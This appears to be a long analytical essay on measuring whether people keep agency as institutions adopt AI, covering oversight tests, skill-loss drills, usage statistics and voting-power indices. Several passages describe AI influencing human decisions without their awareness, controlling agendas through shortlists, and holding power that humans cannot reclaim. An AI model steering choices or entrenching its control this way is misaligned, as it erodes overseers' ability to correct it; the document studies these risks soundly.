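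The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined ‘cognitive surrender’* reports that people accepted the chatbot's answer 80% of the time when it was wrong, so they caught about 20% of its wrong answers. In the experiment that paid people for correct answers and gave them feedback, they caught 42% but still accepted most of the wrong answers, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*.

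Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", or adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. *PAUSE* (2026), which presents a self-reflection tool for AI users, contrasts it with offloading, in which people delegate a task but keep reasoning about it. The two look alike when the AI is right, but planting mistakes in its answers can show which is happening. Slashdot's *'Cognitive Surrender' Leads AI Users To Abandon Logical Thinking, Research Finds* quotes the researchers' view that surrender is "not inherently irrational", since people may do better by following a system that outperforms them. If reviewers catch few of the planted mistakes, they aren't working as a check, whether or not the institution needs one.

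Logic puzzles also differ from professional work, as Shaw pointed out. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice against the evidence, in 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. The radiologists were shown suggested ratings that they thought came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists rated 20% correctly, and even very experienced ones rated only 46% correctly.

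Wrong advice may also discourage people from admitting doubt. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when people are paid to be accurate. An institution could therefore let reviewers mark a case as uncertain and check whether they stop doing so after it introduces AI.

Reviewers can only catch mistakes that are visible to them. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) sets out a framework for human oversight in which catching errors depends on how detectable they are, how capable the reviewer is, and whether the available interventions work. By the housing panel's fifth year, the AI system compiles the files as well as making the recommendations. If it leaves out an applicant's disabled son, even a conscientious member will find nothing wrong with the file. To test members fairly, the city would have to plant a mistake like this and give them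 some way to check the file, such as phoning the applicant.

AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, make human control harder to test. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing the output alone, and need to supervise the agents as they run. A test that plants errors to see whether people catch them would therefore have to include bad actions partway through an agent's task, when a supervisor still has time to stop them.

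The test should also cover what happens after someone raises an objection. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, a forum post, proposes sending human overseers examples they should flag. A commenter replied that such tests focus on expected kinds of failure and miss institutional ones, such as a manager ignoring a correct warning because acting on it could create legal liability. The housing panel has a simpler version of this problem. In its third year, two of its five members might spot every planted mistake but be outvoted by the other three each time. Members would then catch 40% of the mistakes on average, while the panel as a whole would catch none.

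### Doing without the AI

In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues published some of the clearest evidence that using AI can weaken a professional skill. They studied four Polish centres that introduced AI for colonoscopies at the end of 2021. The system highlights possible polyps on the screen while a doctor examines the bowel. After its introduction, the examination date determined whether doctors used AI, so they still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the change with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before the change and 145 of 648 (22.4%) after it.

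The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but loss of skill may not explain all of it. The 19 experienced endoscopists became much busier. The number of colonoscopies, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382, and tired or hurried doctors find less. The patients may also have differed between the periods. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of examinations with AI, which is lower than their unaided rate before the centres introduced AI. Since this kind of AI usually improves detection, something other than skill may have changed. The study also had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI.

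A study of pilots suggests that different skills fade at different rates. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off much of the automation. The pilots' hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If this holds for AI, institutions should worry most about the skills people use to notice that something has gone wrong.

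An institution can test whether it can still work without AI by holding a switch-off drill. The city might withhold the AI's summaries and recommendations from the housing panel for a month while keeping the usual deadline. The system would keep running in the background so that the city could later compare its answers with the panel's. The city would then report how many of the thirty applications the panel decided, how many hours it took, and how many of its decisions independent caseworkers judged sound. These figures mean little without a baseline, so an institution should record how well it performs before it introduces AI.

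The third year was hard to judge earlier because nobody knew whether the three members who had stopped reading could start again. If they return to the old standard in a few weeks, the delegation was still revocable. In the fifth year the drill would fail on the first morning, because the caseworkers have gone and nobody is left to write the files. Recovery time is therefore more informative than a pass or a fail. It might be a month in the third year, but in the fifth it would be a year because new staff would have to be hired.

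In 2023, ChatGPT went offline in Italy after an order from the data protection authority, creating something like an unplanned national drill. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that Italian programmers' output on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Use of tools for getting round the block also rose, so it isn't clear how many programmers had adjusted to working without ChatGPT and how many had regained access to it. In a planned drill, a few participants would probably also get round the restriction by using a chatbot on their phones.

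Short drills can make an institution look more capable than it is in other ways. Staff can work late for a week, or postpone the hardest cases until the system is back. A drill also tests only whether people can take back the process, and taking it back doesn't undo earlier results. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (Shu and Wei, 2026) defines irreversible decisions as those with a large expected cost of reversal, whether physical, strategic, legal, financial or political. The panel might resume reading files next month, but by then other families would be living in the wrongly allocated flats.

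A drill at one firm would also miss the effect of competition from rivals that keep using their AI. A regulator could therefore run a drill across an industry, much as bank regulators test many banks against the same hypothetical crisis. The research organisation RAND has recommended benchmarking reversibility, and drills are one way to do it.

### Losing a skill without losing control

The main objection to using skills as evidence is that people often lose them without losing control. Most drivers cannot repair a gearbox, and few accountants could still keep a large company's books by hand. They depend on others but can switch providers. If endoscopists find more cancers with AI than they ever did alone, patients may be better off even if the doctors' unaided skills fade. A hospital with contracts for two independent AI systems could drop either one, even if its doctors had become worse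 at working without AI.

This is a good reason not to treat every lost skill as a loss of agency. However, taking back a decision still requires some skills. Somebody has to notice that the system is going wrong, judge whether an alternative is better and, if there isn't one, do the work. A car owner who doesn't know how a gearbox works can still tell that the car won't move. But a hospital whose doctors can no longer recognise flat polyps may not find out that its AI system is missing them until the cancers appear, and it would have trouble choosing between the two suppliers. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) similarly count the ability to make informed judgements in one's own field as part of professional autonomy.

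To check the AI, train others and cover a long outage, a health system needs enough endoscopists who can work unaided, though not all of them need to be able to. Testing a sample of endoscopists each year would show whether there are still enough. No single hospital has much reason to pay for this, because each can assume that another still trains its doctors to work without AI.

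## What AI usage records and public statistics show

Unlike planted errors and switch-off drills, AI companies' usage records and governments' figures on wages and policy already exist, and they cover millions of people at little extra cost. But nobody designed them to measure agency, and most of the published usage data discussed here comes from Anthropic's studies of its own products.

### Rating 1.5 million conversations

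*Who's in Charge?* describes the first large-scale attempt to find signs of lost judgment in AI conversations. Under its definition, people are "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments don't reflect their own values, or their actions don't match those values. For example, a woman might use a chatbot while deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. The chatbot might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might talk her into putting jobs ahead of wildlife even though she cares more about wildlife. Or it might draft a public comment that misstates her view, which she submits because she is short of time.

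This definition is narrower than agency. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his own values counts as empowered, even though he can change very little. Losing a skill doesn't count as disempowerment unless the person needs it to see the world accurately or act on their values.

The researchers studied consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They used Clio, an Anthropic tool for analyzing conversations without reading them individually.

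1. A small model filtered out conversations where the question hardly arises, such as purely technical requests.
2. A larger model rated the rest for potential distortion of beliefs, value judgments and actions, from "none" through "mild" and "moderate" to "severe". Asking "should I send this now?" is mild, while leaving many decisions in different areas of life to the chatbot is severe.
3. The larger model described the behaviour behind each rating.
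4. Software grouped similar descriptions, and a model summarised each group.

Over 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rater's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, since a model that always answered "mild" would meet it in all but the severe cases.

| Potential distortion of | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
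| Value judgments | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

These approximate rates come from Anthropic's summary of the study. Distorted actions are the most common problem at the mild and moderate levels but the rarest at the severe level, so the "main" risk depends on the severity cut-off. Severe cases are rare, but if a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, about 76,000 of them would have severe potential to distort beliefs.

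About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind of distortion, compared with roughly 5% on health and under 1% on software. Rates were also higher among users who were in crisis, emotionally attached to the chatbot or dependent on it. Most users had asked for the responses they received. In the action category, the most common pattern was for the chatbot to write a complete script, often a message to a partner or relative, that the user appeared to send unchanged.

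### Potential loss and actual loss

All these rates measure potential distortion, because a transcript rarely shows what a person values. If Ana asks a chatbot to write a difficult message to Marek and answers "perfect", she may have handed over a decision about her relationship, or she may have known what she wanted to tell him and needed help with the wording.

The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it. In 0.018%, users had taken actions that didn't fit their values, such as sending a message they later disowned, saying "it wasn't me". These figures are probably underestimates, since someone who regrets a message has little reason to go back and tell the chatbot.

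Satisfaction is a poor substitute for such evidence. Anthropic found that Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings from users than the baseline. The share fell below the baseline when users showed signs of having made judgments or taken actions that weren't their own. It stayed high when they had acted on a false belief, presumably because they still believed it. A company that looked only at ratings would therefore miss these users.

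The rated conversations are also the only evidence of a trend, because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for a limited time. Among them, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May. The timing matches the release of two new models, but Anthropic can't tell whether the models, the users or the users' habits changed. Better models could have raised the share by failing less often. For example, if 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations are worrying and 400 are complaints about broken code, halving the complaints would raise the worrying share from 1% to 1.25% without changing the number of worrying conversations.

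Random monthly samples would remove the bias from who chooses to leave a rating, but changes in the mix of topics could still affect the overall rate of potential distortion. Anthropic (2026) reports in the March edition of its Economic Index that personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of use on Claude.ai, its consumer service, between November 2025 and February 2026. Since personal topics have the highest rates of potential distortion, the overall rate could rise simply because a larger share of conversations were personal. Separate rates for each topic would show whether that was the reason.

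### How much people hand over

The Economic Index also tracks how people divide work with Claude. Anthropic counts a conversation as automation if the user gives an instruction and takes the result, or only sends feedback until the result is right. A conversation counts as augmentation if the user develops the work with Claude, asks it to check something, or wants to learn.

In its September 2025 edition, Anthropic reported that automation made up 77% of business use through its API, the interface that companies use to build Claude into their own software, and about 50% of use on Claude.ai. By February 2026, according to the March edition, augmentation had risen slightly on Claude.ai and automation had fallen sharply in the API data. Meanwhile, coding was moving from chat to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which splits a job into many small requests. This changed the mix of uses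 being counted, so the fall in API automation doesn't necessarily mean that businesses were taking work back.

The two categories also don't correspond to how much control people have. Someone who asks the AI to revise an email three times to get the tone right is classed as automating, but may well have more say over the result than someone who asks a question about pensions and believes the answer, which is classed as learning and so counts towards augmentation.

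In the June edition, Anthropic (2026) adds a rating from 1 to 5 of how much Claude decides for itself. Claude Code sessions scored 0.37 points higher than conversations in chat and Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. About two thirds of the gap came from people delegating more of the same tasks. For blog posts and articles, the median conversation in chat and Cowork took 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session contained a single human prompt. People may therefore hand over more because they have switched products, without deciding to give up control of their writing.

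Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without approving its individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The drop in approvals doesn't by itself show that experienced users stopped supervising, because they also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic attributes this pattern to a switch from checking every step to watching and stepping in when needed.

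That is plausible, but not every interruption is a correction. In a sample of 500,000, people made 32% of interruptions to correct Claude or supply missing technical context, and 17% because it was slow or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same reasons, they correct Claude in only about 3% of turns. Whether 3% is enough depends on how often Claude goes wrong, and override rates are hard to interpret for the same reason.

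Averages can also hide where people are losing control. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed, but the 99.9th percentile nearly doubled between October 2025 and January 2026, from under 25 minutes to over 45. In the API data, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, where mistakes are probably harder to spot. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, such as emailing a customer, but this does not show that the delegation itself is reversible. A firm can undo each of its agent's edits and still have nobody left who understands the program.

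Counting the decisions people make comes closer to measuring their control than counting their approvals. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a model read about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, listed the meaningful decisions in each, and attributed each one to the user or to Claude. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Most people would call this a sensible division of labour, like that between a client and a builder.

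The 70% probably overstates the users' role, though. When Claude Code stops on its own, the most common reason (35%) is to offer a choice between approaches. A user who picks one has made a planning decision, but Claude provided the options. The same problem arises in the households where wives accept or reject their husbands' ideas.

There is also a limit to how much anyone can check. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If output per employee doubled again, reading it would take the whole week. Nobody needs to read everything, and employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents. But the ratio gives an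 upper limit on how much employees can review directly, regardless of how carefully they say they check in surveys.

### Giving every assistant the same test

Usage records confuse changes in AI systems with changes in the people who use them. A benchmark avoids this by sending every system the same messages. *HumanAgencyBench*, which Benjamin Sturgeon and colleagues published in 2025, tests whether an assistant:

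- asks clarifying questions when a request leaves out something important;
- avoids manipulating the user's values;
- corrects misinformation in the user's message;
- leaves important decisions to the user;
- encourages learning;
- maintains social boundaries, instead of acting as a friend or partner.

Sturgeon and colleagues used language models to write messages from imaginary users and discard unsuitable ones, keeping 500 varied messages for each dimension. A model then scored 20 assistants' replies against detailed criteria. Overall, the assistants' support for agency was low to moderate. Anthropic's models did best overall but worst at avoiding value manipulation, their main weakness, which a single average would have hidden. More capable models did not consistently score higher.

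The dimensions assume a view of what people should want. An assistant loses points for deciding an important question even if the user would gladly have left it to the assistant, much as an index of human decisions penalises driverless cars. Each test is a single exchange with an invented user, so it can't show whether a real person reads the clarifying question, or what she does after six months of asking the same assistant about everything. Scores could rise every year while people handed more decisions to AI, and companies could train assistants to do well on the test.

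A benchmark is more useful alongside usage records than on its own. If the share of worrying conversations keeps rising and each new model does worse on a fixed set of messages, the models are a likely cause. If the scores hold steady, the rise more likely comes from changes in who uses the assistants and what they ask for. Anthropic could not tell these causes apart for the rise it found in 2025, because its users had chosen both the questions and which answers to rate.

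### Labour's share of income

Chatbot logs miss most of the ways people influence a society. If human influence rests partly on the economy's need for workers, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, labour's share of income should fall as that need disappears. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947. (The figure near 60% that Kulveit and colleagues cite uses a different definition.)

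AI cannot explain most of that decline, which was well under way before ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Economists have offered several other explanations:

- Michael Elsby and colleagues argued in 2013 that firms had moved labour-intensive work abroad. They also found that about a third of the apparent decline came from how statisticians divide the income of self-employed people between wages and profits.
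- David Autor and colleagues argued in 2020 that sales had shifted towards very large firms, which spend less of their revenue on wages.
- Dongya Koh and colleagues traced the decline, also in 2020, to a change in accounting that treats spending on software and research as investment.

Recessions move the figure too, since profits usually fall faster than wages at first.

A fall in labour's share of income would need interpreting even if AI caused it. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and pays 60 in wages, then AI raises output to 200 and wages to 90. Labour's share drops from 60% to 45%, although wages have risen by 50%. Workers may still have lost influence, because a smaller share of employers' earnings depends on them. But if workers owned the AI companies through a public fund and could vote on the fund's decisions, the fall would overstate their loss of influence. Labour's share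 can also stay level while most people lose out, if a few thousand AI engineers earn enough to offset everyone else's losses.

Labour's share of income is therefore a slow and ambiguous early warning. It would be more informative alongside evidence of whether workers can still halt production, such as how much output an employer loses during a strike.

### Registers of automated decisions

Some governments publish lists of the algorithms they use. The Netherlands has a national register, and the US government publishes an inventory of AI uses in federal agencies. The US inventory grew from about 700 entries in 2023 to more than 1,700 in 2024. Some of this growth came from real adoption, but the reporting rules had also changed, and agencies had become more used to filling in the forms.

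A short register can mislead as much as a growing one. Britain made its register compulsory for central government departments in February 2024, but the Guardian found that November that no department had registered an AI system since. Departments were using AI during that time, so the lack of new entries reflected poor compliance with the rule.

Registers also count systems rather than decisions. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which unlawfully demanded repayments from more than 400,000 welfare recipients between 2015 and 2019, would have counted as one entry, the same as a chatbot that tells people when the library opens. If an official pasted a case file into a chatbot on her own initiative, the register wouldn't include it.

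Registers would come much closer to measuring control with three more columns: how many decisions each system makes or prepares in a year, how many of those decisions people challenge and get reversed, and how long the department would need to go back to working without the system. Under most current rules, the city's housing system would have the same entry in the fifth year as in the first. The third column would show that the time needed to go back had grown from a few weeks to a year.

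### Whether policy follows public opinion

Political scientists measure collective influence more directly, by checking whether governments do what people want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page published the best-known American study in 2014. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 about proposed policy changes, and recorded whether the government adopted each change within four years. They estimated how the chance of adoption varied with support among average citizens and the affluent, and with the positions of interest groups.

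When Gilens and Page looked only at average citizens' support for a policy, it seemed to affect whether the policy was adopted. Once they accounted for the preferences of affluent citizens and interest groups, that effect fell to almost nothing. Average citizens often got what they wanted, but mainly when richer people wanted it too.

The finding is disputed. In a 2017 analysis of similar data, Alexander Branham and colleagues found that the middle class and the rich agreed on nearly 90% of proposals. Where they disagreed, the rich got their way 53% of the time and the middle class 47%. When two groups agree so often, it is hard to estimate how much influence each one has.

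Many other factors can affect the measure. Politicians persuade voters as well as follow them, so policy and opinion can match because opinion changed. Pollsters mostly ask about proposals already in the news, which leaves out those that never reached the agenda. A divided legislature passes few proposals, even popular ones. About 80 proposals a year are too few to show whether influence has declined since the previous year.

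A government could score very well on responsiveness by using an AI system to predict what most people want and then supplying it. But people would get their way only as long as the predictions were right, and they might be unable to block a policy based on a wrong one. If people also formed their opinions in conversation with the same system, a perfect match between opinion and policy would be even weaker evidence that they controlled policy.

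### What adoption figures leave out

Like the indicators that Kulveit and colleagues propose, the usage figures rise with the use of AI whether or not people are losing anything. If programmers everywhere let AI write all their code, they might be losing control of their software, or they might be building things they never could before. This is the central objection to measuring disempowerment through adoption, and counting usage more accurately would not resolve it.

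Anthropic's data from June links survey answers from about 9,700 users to records of what they did with Claude. People who automated more were more optimistic about AI's effect on their pay, job security and autonomy at work over the next year, and reported learning at about the same rate as others. These results don't establish that heavy delegation empowered them. Enthusiasts may delegate more to begin with, the respondents were far from typical (only 12% were women), and Anthropic points out that skills can erode while people report learning more.

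One remedy is to pair adoption figures with interviews of the people behind them. An interviewer can ask programmers why they let AI write their code, what they still decide, and whether they could stop. Their answers would distinguish many cases that look identical in the logs. However, interviews rely on people knowing how much the AI influenced them.

Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts who hand work to an agent still make the decisions that matter. *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, tested this assumption on 50 professional analysts. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to continue a policy. Four decisions in the analysis each had two defensible answers, and a coin flip determined which one the agent would favour. The agent argued honestly for its assigned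 answer, and the analysts didn't know that it had been assigned one.

The analysts went with the agent 86% of the time, where chance would give 50%. They chose an option 86% of the time when the agent favoured it and 14% of the time when it favoured the other, so the agent's preference had an effect of 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points. This is calculated the same way as control over the green light in Alloy and Abramson's experiment. The analysts behaved as if the coin had settled 72% of the decisions and they had split evenly on the rest.

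Interviews afterwards would have missed most of this. The analysts remembered most of their decisions accurately, and more than half felt the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. When explaining their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. A record of who made each decision could easily have missed it too, because the analysts did make the decisions themselves.

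A seeded-error test would not have caught this influence either, because neither option was wrong and reviewers had no mistake to find. Randomising the agent's preference fills that gap by measuring influence over judgment calls. It doesn't show that following the agent was bad for the analysts, since an analyst with no strong view lost little by taking a reasonable suggestion. The loss is easier to see across a profession. Fifty analysts working alone would lean in different directions, and their disagreements would show how uncertain the answer was. If thousands of analysts use the same agent, its preference could settle thousands of studies the same way.

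Interviews are still necessary, because a test of influence can't show whether people welcome it. A patient who follows her doctor's preference 86% of the time may have chosen that doctor because she wanted such guidance. A practical study would use usage records to pick people who delegate a lot and people who delegate little, interview both groups, and then randomise what the AI suggests to them on a few harmless decisions. Anthropic's linked survey already provides the first half of this design. Adding a question about whether respondents could do the same work without AI next month would cost almost nothing.

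Outside researchers can't easily do the same, because the companies hold the records, write the classifiers and decide what to publish. Researchers could recruit volunteers who agree to share their chat histories, but the sample would be smaller and less typical. A regulator that wanted figures for a whole population would have to require several companies to apply the same classifier to random samples of their traffic.

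## Measuring who can settle outcomes in groups and institutions

Usage records show what individuals hand over to AI, but whether a group keeps control also depends on how its members' decisions combine. On the housing panel, the two careful readers can't change any result once the other three always vote with the system. Since the 1940s, researchers have calculated how much a vote matters under different rules, and a recent RAND model applies related ideas to AI.

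### The RAND model

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, describe institutions in terms of their decisive coalitions. A decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every one of its members. Any three members of the housing panel form a minimal coalition, while any four are decisive but could spare one. Moon and Boudreaux propose three metrics:

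- the distribution of decisive coalitions, or which groups can settle outcomes;
- the size of the minimal coalitions;
- the composition of the minimal coalitions, including how many of their members are human.

The model also includes three ways people can lose agency. Humans may drop out of decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI systems may shape which options reach the humans who decide (agenda control). In the RAND interview *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), Boudreaux calls agenda control the "most subtle" of the three because people don't know about the options an AI system has left out.

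All three routes can lead to the same end state, in which a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. Every other decisive coalition contains it, so each of its members has a veto and nobody outside it can ever change an outcome. Moon and Boudreaux want to monitor how far institutions are from this state, which they treat as the point of irreversibility.

But taken literally, the description also fits some harmless institutions. A jury that must be unanimous has only one minimal coalition for either verdict: all twelve jurors. The end state is alarming only if the coalition consists of AI systems, so its composition matters more than the number of coalitions.

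The end state also doesn't have to be irreversible. The housing panel reaches it in the third year, when the system alone settles every application but the change is still easy to reverse. Its coalitions look identical in the fifth year, when the change is hard to reverse. Boudreaux's reasons for expecting irreversibility come from outside the mathematics: AI systems in control would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from many institutions at once would be costly. MIT describes an economic model that supports the point about skills, in which very accurate AI agents give people less reason to learn, eroding the knowledge a community shares and potentially pushing it past a tipping point.

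It is better to measure people's influence at a given time separately from the probability that they avoid losing it permanently. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a different quantity for each. Coalition counts can inform the first, but the second requires evidence about recovery, such as the results of a switch-off drill.

### How much one vote matters

In 1965 the American lawyer John Banzhaf showed that people can have votes without having any power. The six members of a county board in New York State had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a proposal needed 58 of the 115 to pass. Any two of the three members with the most votes could pass it on their own. The other three held 25 votes between them but could never change a result, because even when one of the top three joined them they had at most 56.

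The Banzhaf index is the probability that a member's vote changes the result if everyone else votes by tossing a coin. Gelman (2003), in *Forming Voting Blocs and Coalitions as a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, writes it as a difference:

power = P(proposal passes if she votes yes) − P(proposal passes if she votes no)

This is the same calculation as for the button and the green light in Alloy and Abramson's experiment. Each member of the all-human housing panel votes alongside four others, who can vote in 16 ways. Her vote decides the outcome in the six where they split two against two, so her power is 6/16, or 0.375.

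Gelman points out that the index treats votes as coin tosses because it uses no information about how people will vote, not because people vote at random. It therefore measures what the rules allow. He also distinguishes power from satisfaction. If 90% of a large committee votes yes, 90% are satisfied with the result, but no individual could have changed it. Similarly, people who like everything an AI system decides may have no power to change its decisions.

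In *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act* (1968), the sociologist James Coleman measured the power of a group as a whole by the share of all possible sets of members that could pass a proposal. For the housing panel, this is 16 of 32 sets, or 50%. The share was far lower for the United Nations Security Council, which originally had 11 members and needed seven votes to pass a resolution, including those of all five permanent members. Of the 2,048 possible sets, 57 could pass one, or 2.8%. Adding four members in the 1960s and requiring nine votes lowered this to 2.6%.

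Coleman's measure matters for collective agency because a group can protect its members from unwanted decisions so well that it can't act. If each of the twelve households with the broken boiler had a veto, none could be billed for a repair against its will, but the boiler would probably stay broken.

### Two AI members on the housing panel

Suppose the city replaces two of the panel's five members with copies of one AI system, which always vote together. The panel now has four independent decision makers: three humans with one vote each and an AI bloc with two. Approving an application still takes three votes.

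For any one human, the other three decision makers can vote in eight ways. Her vote decides the outcome if the AI votes yes and both other humans vote no, or if the AI votes no and both other humans vote yes. Her power is therefore 2/8, or 0.25, down from 0.375. The AI's vote decides the outcome unless the three humans are unanimous, so its power is 6/8, or 0.75. Three of the four minimal coalitions consist of the AI and one human, and the fourth consists of all three humans.

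| AI seats | Power of each human | Power of the AI | Minimal coalitions with the AI | Fewest humans needed to approve | Human-only sets that can approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.375 | none | 0 of 10 | 3 | 16 of 32 |
| 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 6 of 10 | 2 | 5 of 16 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 | 1 | 1 of 8 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 | 0 of 4 |

Coleman's measure is 0.5 in every row, which means the panel can act as easily as before. A city that looked only at how smoothly the panel worked would find nothing wrong. The last column shows an adapted version of the measure that counts only what humans could approve without the AI. It falls from 0.5 to 0.125 with two AI seats.

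The changes are also uneven. The first AI seat leaves each remaining human's power unchanged, the second cuts it by one-third, and the third seat removes it entirely. Someone who extrapolated from the first seat would expect the third to have little effect. Moon and Boudreaux propose their metrics partly to detect this kind of acceleration.

With two AI seats, the three humans split two to one in three quarters of random votes, and in half of those cases the AI sides with the one who is outnumbered. The panel therefore goes against the majority of its human members 37.5% of the time, which could not happen when all five members were human.

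Most of the AI's power comes from voting as a bloc, and humans who did the same would gain power too. In Gelman's example of nine voters under majority rule, each has a power of 0.273. If three of them agree to always vote the way most of the three want, their power rises to 0.391 each and everyone else's drops to 0.156. If five do so, they have 0.375 each and the other four have none. In both cases the bloc's members gain power but the average across all nine voters falls, which Gelman compares to a prisoner's dilemma.

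If two AI systems voted independently, each human on the panel would have 0.375, so an institution needs to know whether its AI members are copies, or so similar that they nearly always agree. The same applies to human members who follow the same assistant. Three humans who always vote as one AI system recommends are equivalent to the case in the last row of the table, even though the panel officially has no AI seats.

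The three remaining humans can also form a bloc. If they agreed to settle each application by a majority among themselves and then vote together, they would control every result. Each would have a power of 0.5, more than any member had on the all-human panel, and the AI would have none. By this measure, the humans can easily neutralise the city's decision to seat two AI members, provided they keep to the agreement.

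A rule could also protect the human members' power. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions for high-stakes decisions, such as military ones. Suppose the city keeps the two AI seats but requires at least two human votes for every approval. The AI and one human can no longer approve an application alone. Each human's power returns to 0.375, and the AI's falls from 0.75 to 0.375. But the panel's power to act drops from 0.5 to 0.31, because only 5 of the 16 possible sets of members can now approve anything. On a housing panel this means more refusals, which would leave applicants worse off.

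### When the system picks the options

Suppose the panel also has to choose one of ten vacant flats to convert for wheelchair users. All five members are human and none simply follows the AI system, but the system draws up a shortlist of two. Every index is the same as if the members had considered all ten flats. Each member still has a Banzhaf power of 0.375, there are ten minimal coalitions of three humans, and Coleman's measure is 0.5.

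The system may still have more influence than any member. Suppose it can predict the members' preferences, perhaps from five years of minutes, and no member is indifferent between any two flats. It can then make a flat win by pairing it with one that a majority likes less. This works for every flat except one that would lose to each of the other nine, and there can be at most one such flat. The system could therefore make any one of at least nine of the ten flats win, even though the vote is fair and every member votes for the flat they prefer.

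A shortlist doesn't have to take control away from people. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) models a process in which the members of a society agree on a pre-selection that excludes only indefensible options. If residents had decided that no flat above the second floor should go to a wheelchair user, a system that applied their rule would be carrying out a collective decision. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) models a deployed AI system itself as a voting rule, so researchers can judge it by the usual standards for voting rules, such as whether it gives everyone's preferences the same weight.

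The city could test the shortlist by sometimes adding a third flat, picked at random from the eight the system left out, without telling the members which one was added. If they often chose the added flat, the system would be excluding flats they wanted. If they rarely did, the shortlist would be saving them time while excluding little that they wanted.

### Counting options instead of votes

Other measures start from what a person could bring about, so they do register a shorter list. Researchers in artificial life and robotics have used one such measure, called empowerment, since 2005. Development economists use the same word differently, to mean a gain in agency. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which it says people would rather own than not, even when they have no bottle to open, because it keeps their options open.

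Empowerment in this sense is the capacity of a communication channel that runs from a person's actions to what she later perceives:

empowerment = the maximum of I(A; S) over all ways of choosing actions

Here A is the action, S is the later state, and I(A; S) is their mutual information, which is how much knowing the action reveals about the state. If actions change nothing, empowerment is zero bits. If they reliably lead to N distinguishable outcomes, it is log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) explains. Cutting the list of flats from ten to two therefore reduces the panel's empowerment from 3.3 bits to 1.

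Empowerment also depends on reliability. It would fall to half a bit if the city's contractors confused the two flats and converted the wrong one 11% of the time, and to zero if they did so half the time.

The measure covers influence that people could use, even if they never do. A resident who never attends council meetings keeps her empowerment as long as she could attend and affect the outcome. This resembles asking people whether they could have decided otherwise, except that researchers calculate the answer from a model of the situation, and that model may be wrong.

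A second measure takes account of how good the options are. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined it to study whether AI systems would tend to seek power, but it can describe people too. Their POWER is the average, over many possible goals, of how well someone in a given situation could do:

POWER = (1 − γ)/γ × average of (V* − R)

V* is the most reward she could collect from now on under a given goal, and R is the reward for where she is now, which she can no longer change. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count less, and the fraction in front puts the result on a per-step scale.

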